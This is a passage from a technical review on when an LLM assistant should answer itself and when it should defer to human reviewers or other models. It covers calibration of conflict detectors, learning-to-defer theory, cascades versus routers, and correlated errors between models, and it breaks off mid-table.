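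Tests on changed traffic gave mixed results. Jung and colleagues calibrated their judges on answers from one group of chatbots and tested them on answers from another. At every target, more than 90% of runs still succeeded, and at the 85% target the share of cases answered fell from 63% to 55%. This result is encouraging, but the users' questions came from the same source throughout. When Guo and colleagues moved to a different domain, the share of requests for which an inadequate answer was kept rose to 8.1%, above their 5% limit. In the pilot they recalibrated every week, which was enough for that customer-service traffic.

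When Ashok and May tested probes on datasets left out of training, the probes saved even more computation, 81% on average, but accuracy fell by an average of 2.3 points. Accuracy had risen slightly when the probes were trained on the same datasets. The two averages cover different mixes of tasks, but greater savings alongside lower accuracy are still worrying, since a router relies on its detector to become less confident when a request is unfamiliar.

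A model update can invalidate the calibration even if the requests stay the same. Pham Van and Tran trained a small network to estimate whether statements from Qwen were true, then applied it to statements from Llama. ECE was about 0.10, compared with 0.02 to 0.03 after they retrained the network on Llama's statements. Conflicts also differ between models. Hossain and colleagues tested four models and found 1,287 officeholder questions that caused a conflict in at least one of them, but only six that caused a conflict in all four. Labels that record where the old model failed may therefore be of little use for predicting where its replacement will fail.

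Guo and colleagues replaced their top model for some queries midway through the pilot and found that they didn't need to retrain the router. But this was a mild test, because they use thresholds to decide whether the cheaper models' answers are good enough, and those models had not changed. When the model being judged changes, the operator should run the calibration requests through the new version and grade its answers. For the fiscal-year assistant this takes fairly little work, since the correct months are the same as before.

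### Conflicts hidden in the average

A router can meet an overall error limit while missing every conflict. If 2% of requests contain a conflict and the assistant fails on exactly those requests, a calibration set of 500 would contain about ten failures. Conformal risk control with a 5% limit would allow up to 24, so the router could defer nothing and still meet the limit.

Good overall calibration can also hide a detector's failure to distinguish requests that contain a conflict from those that don't. Suppose a detector gives 1,000 requests a risk of 5% each, and 50 of them go wrong, so its calibration looks perfect. If 40 of the requests contain a conflict and 30 of those fail, the real risk is 75% for requests with a conflict and about 2% for the rest. An operator would have to measure calibration separately for the two groups to see the difference.

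Very little published work turns detector scores into reliable probabilities. *ConflictScore* (2026) measures the accuracy of yes-or-no decisions, although it describes the results as calibration. GPT-5.4-mini was correct on 90% of cases with a conflict and 96% of those without, but the conflicts were between pieces of evidence, not between instructions and a model's priors. *NOVA* (2026) trains models to give better-calibrated confidence when retrieved passages contradict each other or the model's own knowledge, but it does so by teaching the model to fall back on its own knowledge. For a company whose year starts in April, the model would go back to assuming a January start.

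*ERA* (2026) comes closest. It compares expected calibration error (ECE) across several combinations of model knowledge and document quality, including cases where the model knows the answer but the documents are noisy. There, a training method designed to make the model express uncertainty gave clearly lower ECE than standard training. This is evidence that calibration can differ between kinds of conflict, but the conflicts involve unreliable documents rather than legitimate instructions that a model ignores.

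A detector's false alarm rate can vary widely across types of question. On Mistral-7B, Hossain and colleagues' probe wrongly flagged 10% of questions without a conflict overall, but 29% of those about heads of state and 26% of those about chief executives. The rate was between 6% and 13% for the three more common types of office.

The remedy is to set a separate threshold for each group that matters, as in the example with 99 failures, where the threshold was calculated from failures alone. Finding enough failures is hard, as it is when training a probe, and a separate guarantee for each kind of instruction would need its own set. Writing test questions about the fiscal calendar would be much easier, but the guarantee would then apply to questions like those and not necessarily to the ones employees ask.

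## When deferring pays: the theory of learning to defer

A router needs more than a trustworthy probability that the model will fail to decide whether to defer a request, because a reviewer takes time and sometimes gets the answer wrong too. The theory of *learning to defer* is about how a system can learn from examples to weigh the reviewer's delay and possible errors against the risk of letting the model answer.

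### From Chow's rule to the deferral loss

In the simplest version, declining to answer carries a fixed penalty. Chow described the best rule for this case in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), a paper on pattern-recognition systems. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and c for declining. If the system's best answer is right with probability p, the average penalty for answering is 1 − p. The system should answer when this is below c, which means p is above 1 − c. At c = 0.2, it answers whenever p is above 0.8. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, it makes no difference whether p is 0.88 or 0.96, so a detector mainly has to be accurate around the threshold.

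*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probability estimates contain errors, and that separate thresholds for different classes of data then give a better trade-off. This is another reason to give a router a separate threshold for each kind of request.

A fixed cost is too simple when somebody else answers instead, because that answer may also be wrong. Madras and colleagues introduced learning to defer in 2018 to allow for this. The theory uses *expert* for whoever receives the deferred request, whether a person or another model. For a request x with correct answer y, the *deferral loss* is

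L = 1{h(x) ≠ y} if the model answers, and L = c(x, y) if the system defers

Here h(x) is the model's answer, and 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. A common choice for the cost is c(x, y) = 1{expert is wrong} + c₀, where c₀ is the cost of consulting the expert as a fraction of the cost of an error.

The optimal rule follows from comparing the two averages for each request. Answering costs the model's chance of error, while deferring costs the expert's chance of error plus the price. The system should therefore defer when

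1 − P(model right | x) > P(expert wrong | x) + c₀

Suppose a reviewer is right on 95% of the fiscal-year assistant's requests, and a review costs $5 where an error costs $50, so c₀ is 0.10. Deferring costs 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15, so the assistant should keep any request it has a more than 85% chance of handling correctly. If an error cost $500, c₀ would be 0.01 and the threshold would rise to 94%. The threshold can't exceed 95%, however expensive errors become, because the reviewer is wrong 5% of the time.

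The table applies the rule to the calibration example, in which a detector sorted 1,000 requests into three groups and overstated the risk in each. All values are in units of one error.

| Policy | Assistant's errors | Reviewer's errors | Price of reviews | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Defer the 50 requests with an observed risk above 0.15 | 10 | 2.5 | 5 | 17.5 |
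| Defer the 200 requests with a stated risk above 0.15 | 4 | 10 | 20 | 34 |
| Defer everything | 0 | 50 | 100 | 150 |

With the uncalibrated risks, the router does worse than no router. The middle group of 150 requests isn't worth deferring even if reviews are free, because the reviewer would make 7.5 errors on it and the assistant makes 6. With correct probabilities, the router saves only 2.5 errors, while a detector that flagged exactly the 20 failures would bring the total to 3. Most of the possible gain therefore depends on a better detector, and no deferral rule can make up for a weak one.

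### A loss that training can minimise

The rule above depends on probabilities that nobody knows, so a system has to learn from examples when to defer. The model and deferral rule that minimise the deferral loss on those examples are hard to find by training, because training adjusts weights in small steps that reduce the loss, and the deferral loss changes only when a decision flips. A small step usually flips no decisions, so the loss stays the same and doesn't indicate which way to adjust the weights.

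Searching for the best rule by other means is hard too. *Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) studies the simplest case, in which both the model and the deferral rule separate cases with a straight line or plane. Even when some such pair makes no errors, no efficient algorithm can guarantee finding a pair that beats coin-flipping by a fixed margin, unless NP = RP, which most computer scientists think is false. Without deferral, linear programming efficiently finds a perfect linear model whenever one exists. The paper also gives an exact method, but it works only for problems of moderate size.

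Researchers therefore minimise a *surrogate loss*, a smooth function that stands in for the deferral loss. A surrogate is *Bayes-consistent* if minimising it over all possible functions, with unlimited data, also minimises the deferral loss. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave the first such surrogate for tasks with more than two possible answers. They add "defer" to the list of answers and train one network to divide its probability among all the options. If m is the expert's answer to a training example, the loss is

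L = −log p(y) − 1{m = y} log p(defer)

The first term is the usual classification loss, which falls as the network gives the correct answer more probability. The second term applies only where the expert was right, and it falls as the network gives deferral more probability.

To see why this is consistent, take many requests that look the same to the network. On average, the log term for each answer is weighted by the probability that the answer is correct, and the log term for deferral by the probability that the expert is right. The loss is lowest when the network's probabilities are proportional to these weights. Suppose "April to June" is correct with probability 0.7, "January to March" with probability 0.3, and the reviewer is right with probability 0.95. The weights add up to 1.95, so the network should give 0.36 to April to June, 0.15 to January to March and 0.49 to deferral. Deferral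 gets the highest probability exactly when the expert is more likely to be right than the most likely answer is, which is the optimal rule when reviews are free.

Mozannar and Sontag train the classifier and the deferral rule together so that the classifier can specialise. In their example, the expert is perfect on the larger of two groups of cases, and a linear classifier can handle only the smaller one. A classifier trained alone is fitted to both groups and probably fails to separate the classes in either. With joint training, the larger group can go to the expert and the classifier can get the smaller one right.

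### Estimating whether the expert will be right

If each review carries a penalty, the router needs the actual probability that the expert is right so that it can subtract the penalty from it. It can recover this probability from Mozannar and Sontag's network as p(defer) / (1 − p(defer)), which gives 0.95 in the fiscal-year example. But nothing in training keeps p(defer) below one half, and above that point the formula gives a value greater than 1, which can't be a probability.

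Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, simulated an expert with a 75% chance of being right on five classes of images and a 20% chance on five others. The network's estimate of the expert's accuracy was above 1 on 39.4% of the test images. Even after they capped those estimates at 1, the expected calibration error was 7.58%.

Verma and Nalisnick's alternative, which is also Bayes-consistent, uses a separate yes-or-no classifier for each possible answer and another for whether the expert will be right. The expert classifier passes its score through a sigmoid, so its output can't exceed 1. In the same simulation, its calibration error was 3.01%. They warn that these one-vs-all classifiers may do worse with little data or very uneven classes, and an operator studying rare conflicts is likely to have both problems.

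### Rules for a model that is already trained

The operator of a finance assistant usually can't retrain the language model and needs a *post-hoc* rule, which takes the model as it is. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2022) proposed two such rules in *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*. They wanted to avoid a flaw in joint training that appears when consulting the expert carries a penalty. In a natural extension of Mozannar and Sontag's loss, the penalty adds some weight to every wrong answer. With 100 possible answers and a penalty of 0.10, the network's target for an answer that is certainly correct is only 0.10 when the expert is wrong, against 0.009 for each incorrect answer. Such small gaps are hard to learn from limited data. When Narasimhan and colleagues trained a small image classifier with a larger one as its expert, the small one's accuracy fell as the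 penalty rose, even on its training images.

The first remedy is to leave the price out of training. The system estimates the chance that the model is right and the chance that the expert is wrong, then applies the optimal rule directly, so the operator can change the price without retraining. For the fiscal-year assistant, the first estimate could come from a calibrated conflict detector and the second from a record of the reviewer's past answers.

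Errors in these estimates do limited damage. Suppose the model's estimated accuracy is off by 0.05 and the reviewer's by 0.03. The router can then choose wrongly only if the true expected losses from keeping and deferring the request differ by 0.08 or less, so a wrong choice adds at most 0.08 to the expected loss. Narasimhan and colleagues prove a similar but looser bound for the general case, in which estimation errors can also change which answer the model picks.

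The second remedy is to train a small classifier to make the decision directly. In training, each past request counts toward deferring with a weight of 1 if the model was wrong and 0 if it was right. It also counts toward keeping the model's answer, with a weight equal to the loss from deferring, which is 0.10 if the reviewer was right and 1.10 if not. This method needs records of the reviewer's answers, but it avoids estimating two probabilities separately.

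Few training examples help a model learn when to defer. *Learning to Defer for Causal Discovery with Imperfect Experts* (2025) shows that when there is no penalty for consulting the expert, a case has no effect on training if the model and the expert are both right or both wrong, because the loss is the same whoever answers. If the assistant is wrong on 20 of 1,000 requests, and a reviewer is wrong on a random 5%, there are about 19 requests where only the reviewer is right and 49 where only the assistant is. The other 932 have no effect on training. If there is a penalty for consulting, they count against deferral, but they still don't help to identify the 19 requests worth sending.

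### Guarantees for limited models

Bayes consistency assumes that the system can choose among all possible functions, but a real system chooses from a restricted set, such as linear rules. Mozannar and colleagues therefore asked for *realizable consistency*, which requires that minimising the surrogate find a combination of model and deferral rule with zero loss whenever the restricted set contains one. They showed that the earlier surrogates can fail this requirement. In a synthetic task where a perfect combination of linear model and linear deferral rule existed, all the earlier methods they tried failed to find it.

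The cause is that Mozannar and Sontag's loss has separate terms for answering and deferring, even when the expert is right and the model could be too, so both choices are equally good. In these cases, the lowest possible loss is 1.39, reached when probability is split evenly between the answer and deferral. A model with limited capacity may therefore use some of it on cases it could leave to the expert. Mozannar and colleagues replaced the two terms with −2 log(p(y) + p(defer)) for cases where the expert is right. This is zero whenever the two probabilities add up to 1, however the network divides them.

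They could not determine whether their loss was also Bayes-consistent. In *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*, Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024) proved that it is and described a wider family of losses with similar guarantees. Some of these also work for general costs, including a fixed cost per consultation.

These results matter most for systems that train a classifier and its deferral rule together. For a router in front of an already trained language model, weak detectors and scarce examples of failure are probably much bigger obstacles than the choice of surrogate loss.

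### Several experts

With several experts, the optimal rule is to pick the option with the lowest expected cost. Suppose a stronger model is right on 90% of ordinary requests at a price of 0.02, for an expected cost of 0.12, while the reviewer costs 0.15. Ordinary requests should then go to the stronger model. If it is right on only 60% of questions about the fiscal calendar, its expected cost for those is 0.42, and they should go to the reviewer.

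*Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (Verma, Barrejon and Nalisnick, 2023) extends both the softmax and the one-vs-all loss to multiple experts. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) gives a general method for building a surrogate loss, which adds one term per expert, weighted by 1 − cⱼ(x, y), where cⱼ is the cost of consulting expert j. It also proves bounds on how far the true deferral loss can be from its minimum when the surrogate is close to its own.

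For the logistic loss, in the simplest case, that distance is at most √2 × (number of experts + 1) × √gap, where the gap is how far the surrogate is above its minimum. With one expert and a gap of 0.01, the bound is 0.28. With nine experts and the same gap, it is 1.41, which guarantees nothing about a loss that never exceeds 1. The theorem is good evidence that the method optimizes for the right thing, but an operator can learn little from it about how well a particular router will perform.

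Adding experts can also make training worse. If nine experts are all right about an example, the sum has nine deferral terms and one for the correct answer, so the network's target for that answer is only 0.1. *When More Experts Hurt* (2026) studies the resulting drop in the classifier's accuracy. According to *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026), even redundant experts can cause this drop, and one proposed correction is to credit only one winning expert.

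Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) distinguish *single-stage* deferral, which trains the predictor and the deferral rule together, from *two-stage* deferral, which trains only the rule. In the two-stage version, the finished model is one of the experts, as it is for a router. They derive losses that combine Bayes consistency, realizable consistency and bounds of the kind above. In the two-stage setting, this result holds for two experts, such as the assistant and a single reviewer, and extends to more under further assumptions.

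### Training on a budget, and learning on the job

To learn when to defer, a system needs to know how each expert would have answered. Standard methods ask every expert about every training example. DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025), in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, reduce that expense. For each example, their algorithm does the following:

1. It picks one expert at random.
2. It checks how much the deferral rules that still fit the data disagree about that expert.
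3. It consults the expert with a probability that grows with the disagreement.
4. It gives rarely sampled cases more weight, so that the selection doesn't bias the result.

In their experiments, this matched the accuracy of standard training with fewer than 40% of the consultations. With 2,000 examples and three experts, that would mean fewer than 2,400 consultations instead of 6,000. The algorithm assumes that the correct answers are known. This suits the fiscal calendar, since the operator can write test questions with known answers and pay only for the reviewers' time. But the budget covers only training. To limit reviews in operation, an operator can use a constraint from Mozannar and colleagues that caps the share of requests the system may defer.

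The available experts and their accuracy can also change over time. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns as it handles requests. At each step it sees a request and the experts available, chooses an action, and learns only whether that action gave the right answer. It sometimes chooses at random to learn about the alternatives. In the version with the most general guarantee, the probability of a random action falls to 10% after 1,000 requests and 1% after a million.

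They measure *regret*, the system's total loss minus that of the best fixed rule chosen with hindsight. Under their assumptions, which include linear scoring rules, regret grows no faster than T^(2/3) over T requests. The bound on average regret per request therefore shrinks slowly, and cutting it by a factor of ten takes 1,000 times as many requests. They tested a variant on 100,000 news stories in four categories, with three simulated experts whose knowledge and availability changed over time. The experts the system consulted were usually right, and its overall accuracy rose.

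To keep costs between 0 and 1, Dang and colleagues divide the experts' costs by 1.1 in this test but leave the cost of a model error at 1. An operator who copied this scaling would set the threshold for deferring too high. In the fiscal-year example, the cost of deferral would fall from 0.15 to 0.136 and the threshold would rise from 0.85 to 0.864. If a review cost half as much as an error, the divisor would be 1.5 and the threshold would rise from 0.45 to 0.63, so the system would defer far too often.

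Getting feedback is a bigger problem. When the assistant reports the wrong months, the employee may never notice, so a router that keeps the request gets no sign that it failed. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a setting closer to this one, in which a fixed language model answers or defers, and human feedback arrives late and only on some cases. The system learns how accurate the model is at each level of stated confidence. That could work for ordinary errors, but probably not for confident ones like those that Wu and Xiao found on redefined words. If the router keeps every confident answer, it may never collect the examples that would reveal the conflicts. Sending a small random sample of kept requests for review would fix this. If each review counts as 0.10 of an error, a 1% sample of 10,000 requests would add the equivalent of ten errors.

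### What counts as the correct answer

Researchers developed learning to defer on tasks such as recognising images, detecting hate speech and reading chest X-rays. The theory takes the correct label y as given. When an instruction conflicts with the model's prior, y depends on which should take precedence, and the operator has to decide that before the formulas apply. If the labels always treat the supplied document as correct, an assistant that sensibly ignores a satirical article is marked wrong, and the router learns to send similar requests to a reviewer.

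A judge with the wrong prior can distort the labels in the other direction. If the assistant handles the fiscal calendar correctly 98% of the time, but the judge marks 30% of its correct answers as failures, the assistant's measured accuracy is about 69%. That is well below the 0.85 threshold, so the router would defer requests that the assistant almost always gets right.

Using the reviewer's answers as labels creates another bias because it makes the reviewer appear perfect. Hou and colleagues' guarantee relies on this convention. In the fiscal-year example, it would lower the apparent cost of deferral from 0.15 to 0.10 and raise the threshold to 0.90. Mozannar and colleagues keep the labels separate from the expert's answers. In their X-ray example, the label could come from a consensus of three or more radiologists, while the expert is a single radiologist outside that group.

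Some requests are ambiguous even to a careful reader. Suppose that when employees paste in a subsidiary's "Q1 results", 60% mean the parent company's calendar and 40% mean the subsidiary's. An assistant that always uses the parent's calendar will be wrong 40% of the time. A reviewer who has to guess does no better, so deferring has an expected loss of 0.50 (0.40 for errors plus a 0.10 penalty for deferring), and the assistant should answer the request itself. If the reviewer can find out which calendar the employee meant, and so is right 95% of the time, the expected loss from deferring falls to 0.15. Mozannar and Sontag's theory covers both cases because it lets the expert use information that the model lacks. The employee has that information too, so the theory can treat a clarifying question as deferral to another expert, with a penalty for the nuisance of answering it.

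The theory also applies when a company changes its calendar, provided that x includes the instruction. Dang and colleagues require a stable relation between requests and correct answers, because an expert's reliability can't be measured without one. The relation holds if the new calendar appears in the system prompt, since the request then changes along with its answer. If the change appears only in an email to staff, the same request has a new correct answer, and everything the router learned about it is out of date.

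### When the expert shares the prior

A reviewer can share the model's prior. For example, an outside contractor who is used to calendar years may also read "Q1" as January to March. Suppose this contractor is right on 99% of ordinary requests but only 40% of those about the fiscal calendar. If 7% of the requests sent for review concern the fiscal calendar, average accuracy is still about 95%, and a router that uses this average assigns every deferral a cost of 0.15.

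For the calendar questions, the true expected loss from deferring is 0.60 + 0.10 = 0.70, so the assistant should keep any question that it handles correctly more than 30% of the time. A router using the average would defer a question that the assistant has a 50% chance of answering correctly, which raises the expected loss from 0.50 to 0.70. Better conflict detection would make results worse here, because it would send more of these questions to someone who gets most of them wrong.

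The optimal rule already accounts for this because it uses the expert's chance of error on each request. In practice, the operator has to measure the reviewer's accuracy on conflicts separately. A few dozen test questions about the calendar, mixed into the reviewer's ordinary work, would show whether accuracy on them is closer to 40% or 95%. Putting the company's calendar at the top of the review screen would take even less work.

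### Free text

The losses of Mozannar and Sontag and of Verma and Nalisnick need a fixed list of possible answers, which free-form text doesn't have. The simplest workaround is to grade each of the model's answers as right or wrong and use a post-hoc rule, which needs only those grades and the cost of deferral. The router then decides on the whole answer at once, even if only one phrase in it is wrong.

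Rayan and Tewari (2025), in *Learning to Partially Defer for Sequences*, extend the theory to parts of an output. In their token-level version, a deferral rule looks at the request and the text so far, then decides whether the model or the expert supplies the next token. If rⱼ is the rule's score at token j, and a positive score means deferral, the surrogate is

Lⱼ = (model's loss at token j) × φ(rⱼ) + (cost of the expert at token j) × φ(−rⱼ)

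where φ is a smooth, decreasing function such as log(1 + e^(−z)). A large expected loss from the model pushes the score up, and a high cost pushes it down. Rayan and Tewari prove that this is Bayes-consistent for a fixed model, as long as the losses and costs are bounded and the expert's cost is never zero.

The expert must be able to continue a text one token at a time, which is easy for a larger language model but impractical for a human reviewer. For experts who can't do this, a one-time version picks a single point from which the expert writes the rest. That point can be anywhere from the start, where the expert does the whole task, to the end, where the model does. In tests on summarizing news and planning short routes through a set of cities, both versions balanced cost and accuracy better than deferring whole outputs.

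Partial deferral could help with conflicts because the model's prior may override an instruction at a single word. If the assistant is about to write "January" after "Q1 runs from", an expert could supply "April" and let it continue. But the method scores each token separately, so a wrong month counts no more than a clumsy adverb unless the operator gives it a higher loss. Deferral can also come too late. When an employee asks for Q1 revenue, the assistant chooses the months while querying the database, before it writes any of the answer. The deferral rule would have to cover the query too, because changing a single word in the answer would not fix a total for the wrong months.

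## Sending the request to another model

Deferral theory treats both a second model and a human reviewer as experts with a price and an error rate. A second model is usually much cheaper and faster than a person. However, it was probably trained on much of the same text as the first model, so it may share the prior that conflicts with the instructions.

### Routers and cascades

A router chooses before any answer exists:

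1. It reads the request, and sometimes also the system prompt and information about each model.
2. It estimates how well each model would answer.
3. It picks one, weighing expected quality against price.
4. The user gets that model's answer without a further check.

A cascade judges an answer first:

1. The cheapest model answers.
2. A scorer rates the answer, for example by its token probabilities.
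3. If the score is above a threshold, the user gets the answer.
4. Otherwise the next model answers, and so on until an answer passes or no models are left.

Suppose the first model costs c₁ per request and the second c₂, the system sends a share q of requests to the second, and the router itself costs c₀. The average cost per request is

Router: c₀ + (1 − q)c₁ + qc₂

Cascade: c₁ + qc₂, plus the cost of the scorer if it isn't free

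The first answers that the cascade discards add qc₁ to its cost. In the invented example below, the small model costs 1 unit, the large one 10 and the router 0.1, and the scorer is free. The small model fails on 100 of 1,000 requests. The large model corrects 80% of those failures but gets 5% of the small model's successes wrong. The router and the cascade each send 200 requests to the large model, but the cascade catches more failures because it selects requests using the small model's answers.

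| System | Cost per request | Failures sent on | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model only | 1.0 | 0 | 100 |
| Router | 2.9 | 50 | 67.5 |
| Cascade | 3.0 | 70 | 50.5 |
| Large model only | 10.0 | 100 | 65 |

Here the cascade outperforms the large model at less than a third of the price because it keeps most of the small model's correct answers.

Conflict with a prior weakens the case for a cascade in two ways. First, when the fiscal-year assistant wrongly reports January to March, its answer looks as confident as a correct one, so a scorer based on confidence may catch no more failures than a router would. The cascade keeps its advantage only if the scorer checks which months the answer used. Second, the best destination may cost the same as the first model, since it has to follow the instruction but doesn't have to be bigger. If both models cost 10, the router costs 10.1 per request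 and the cascade costs 12.

### From FrugalGPT to current routers

FrugalGPT (2024) set the pattern for cascades. It learns one fixed order of models from past data and uses a small language model to score each answer and decide whether to try the next model. RouteLLM (2025) set the pattern for routers. It predicts whether a strong model's answer would beat a weak one's, using verdicts from a language model and votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models. On a set of conversational questions, its best version closed half of the quality gap between the weaker Mixtral 8x7B and GPT-4 by sending 13.4% of requests to GPT-4, while random routing needed to send 49.0%. These votes and verdicts are poorly suited to predicting conflict between instructions and a model's priors, because a voter who doesn't know the company's calendar may well prefer a fluent answer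 about the wrong months.

Newer designs in the survey by Moslem and Kelleher would be easier to adapt. UniRoute groups similar requests and records each model's error rate in each group, which is close to a table of failure rates by model and type of instruction. Arch-Router uses a small language model to apply routing rules written by the operator, so one rule could send every question about fiscal periods to a model that handles them well. Either design would have to take the system prompt into account, because the question "What was our Q1 revenue?" doesn't show whether the company's fiscal year starts in January or April.

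Moslem and Kelleher compared published results on three common benchmarks and found that the methods shared no metric, set of models or measure of cost, so it is hard to tell which router is best. They also describe *routing collapse*, in which a router picks the most expensive model more often as the budget grows, even when a cheaper one would do. The candidates' predicted scores are often nearly tied, so small errors change which model the router picks. When instructions conflict with a model's priors, routing collapse could lower quality as well as waste money, because larger models have sometimes followed their priors more often than smaller ones.

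### When another stage helps

There is little reason to use more than two models in a cascade. Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, built cascades from eight models and tested them on five benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and coding, with nine ways of scoring the first answer. For each budget, he chose the models and thresholds on half of the questions and measured accuracy on the other half. Averaged over budgets, two-model cascades beat the best affordable single model by 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points. Allowing more than two models brought no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons, and the largest gain was 0.43 points.

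Longer cascades often looked better on the questions used to choose them, so part of the problem was overfitting. The scores mattered too. An answer is worth escalating only if the first model is wrong *and* the next one is right. Bouchard derives a formula for how much a score improves accuracy over escalating at random, averaged over all possible escalation rates. For two models it is

gain = π₁(1 − π₁)(A₁ − ½) − π₂(1 − π₂)(A₂ − ½)

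Here π₁ and π₂ are the two models' accuracies. A₁ is the score's AUROC for separating the first model's right answers from its wrong ones, and A₂ is the same score's AUROC for the second model's answers. If the models are right 80% and 90% of the time and A₁ is 0.8, the first term is 0.16 × 0.3, or 4.8 points. If the score is unrelated to whether the second model is right (A₂ = 0.5), the second term is zero and the gain is the full 4.8 points. If A₂ is also 0.8, the second term is 2.7 points and the gain falls to 2.1, because both models get many of the escalated questions wrong.

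Bouchard simulated scores with an AUROC of 0.9 for the current model. Allowing a third model added 0.44 to 1.07 points on four of the five benchmarks when the scores reflected only the current model's correctness. The gain disappeared when the scores mostly reflected difficulty shared by all the models, and on three benchmarks escalating by score was then slightly worse than escalating at random.

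A detector trained to recognise whether a conflict is present is likely to have the same weakness, because it gives high scores to requests where any model with the same prior is at risk, including the second one. A router needs to predict where the first model will fail and the second will not. Two of Bouchard's nine scores were trained on this difference. One of them gave the largest two-model gain on three benchmarks but the smallest on a fourth, so training on the difference doesn't guarantee a good score.

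### Errors that models share

Different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second set, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

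Switching to another company's model does little to avoid shared errors. In the analysis of the 71 models, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only 2.2 points more often than otherwise similar models from different companies. Accuracy had a larger effect. Predicted agreement rose by 13.5 points when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. The strongest models, which are the obvious choices for a difficult request, are therefore the most alike in their errors.

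These figures show how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, but whether switching helps depends on how often the second model is right when the first is wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) provides some evidence on this. The best single model answered 90.5% of the questions correctly, and at least one model was right on 98.4%. Some other model was therefore right on about 83% of the best model's errors. Switching would probably fix fewer errors than that, because nobody knows in advance which model will be right, and some of the right answers may be lucky guesses. A majority vote of 15 models scored only 84.3%, because models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

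Agreement between models is weak evidence that an answer is right. If a cascade sends the fiscal-year assistant's answer to be checked by a second model that also interprets Q1 as January to March, the second model will approve the error. Kim and colleagues found this pattern when they used one model's answers to grade another's. The grading model overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

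Different models' errors may overlap much less when caused by conflict than when caused by a lack of knowledge. Two models can learn the same usual meaning for a symbol but differ in whether they drop it when told to. On Wu and Xiao's redefinition items, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed on 37.0% and GPT-6-astra on 0.2%. Even if DeepSeek also failed on every item that GPT-6-astra did, switching to GPT-6-astra would have fixed more than 99% of DeepSeek's failures. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, conflicts over officeholders also rarely affected all four models.

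### What a shared prior costs

In the calibration example, the fiscal-year assistant gets 10 of the 50 highest-risk requests wrong. Suppose the second model repeats a share s of those errors and also gets wrong 2% of the 40 requests that the assistant handles correctly. Suppose also that each call counts as 0.02 of an error. Sending all 50 requests then prevents 10(1 − s) errors and adds 0.8 new ones, and the calls count as 1 more.

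| Share of failures repeated (s) | Second model's accuracy on all 1,000 requests | Net gain from switching, in errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97.8% | 7.2 |
| 0.5 | 97.0% | 3.2 |
| 0.9 | 96.2% | −0.8 |

Switching is no longer worthwhile once s reaches 0.82. The second model's overall accuracy hardly changes between the rows, so an operator can't tell from a general benchmark which row applies. The operator has to collect requests the assistant failed on and run each candidate model on them. Twenty failures would give only a rough estimate. If a candidate repeated ten of them, the true share of repeated failures could be anywhere from about 27% to 73%.

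### Reasoning models as a destination

A model that reasons before answering is a natural candidate, given the results of *Inverse IFEval* and of Lee and colleagues. Both compared closely related reasoning and ordinary models, so their results are fairly good evidence that reasoning itself helps.

Two studies of other tasks, neither of which tested priors, suggest this may not be a general rule. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports that reasoning models recovered from errors two to three times as often as ordinary ones on mathematics and broad-knowledge questions, but less often on a test of logic. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) compared reasoning and ordinary models from the same series on questions about what other people believe or intend. The reasoning models did better on one benchmark, but the ordinary models did better in every pairing on another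 and in most pairings on a third.

An operator may not need a different model, since many models let the user switch reasoning on. Some routers already decide whether to use reasoning for each request. The vLLM Semantic Router, for example, sends a request to a reasoning model if the request looks complex enough. To handle conflict, the router would have to turn reasoning on whenever an instruction redefines something, even if the question looks easy.

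### When to make the decision

A router that decides only at the start of a conversation can miss a conflict that appears later. Chen, Liu and Yu (2026), in *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?*, studied this in simulated customer service, where an AI agent talks to a customer, looks up records and changes orders or bookings. After each customer message, a router labels the conversation simple or complex. Once it is labeled complex, the rest of the conversation follows a stricter procedure, in which the agent can raise contradictions with the customer and must recheck every change before making it. The agent uses the same model under both procedures. In this study, "conflict" means that the customer's wishes, company policy and the records are inconsistent with one another, so the results are more relevant to when a router should decide than to conflicts with a model's priors.

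In the retail tasks, the router escalated 29 conversations, and in most of them the opening request had looked routine. The conflict appeared only later, for example when the agent found that an item was out of stock or when the customer changed the payment method just before an exchange. For airline bookings, the router escalated all 80 conversations in the set chosen for conflict, 49 at the opening message and 31 later. A router that checked only the first message would have missed those 31 and most of the retail cases.

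It is less clear that the stricter procedure improved the results. The table shows how many retail tasks the agent completed in at least three of four attempts, first with the ordinary procedure and then with the router.

| Agent (simulated customer) | 61 tasks with conflict | Other 53 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 (Gemini 2.5) | 37 → 45 | 30 → 29 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 (Gemini 2.5) | 48 → 53 | 48 → 36 |
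| Gemini 3.5 (Gemini 3.5) | 41 → 45 | 48 → 48 |

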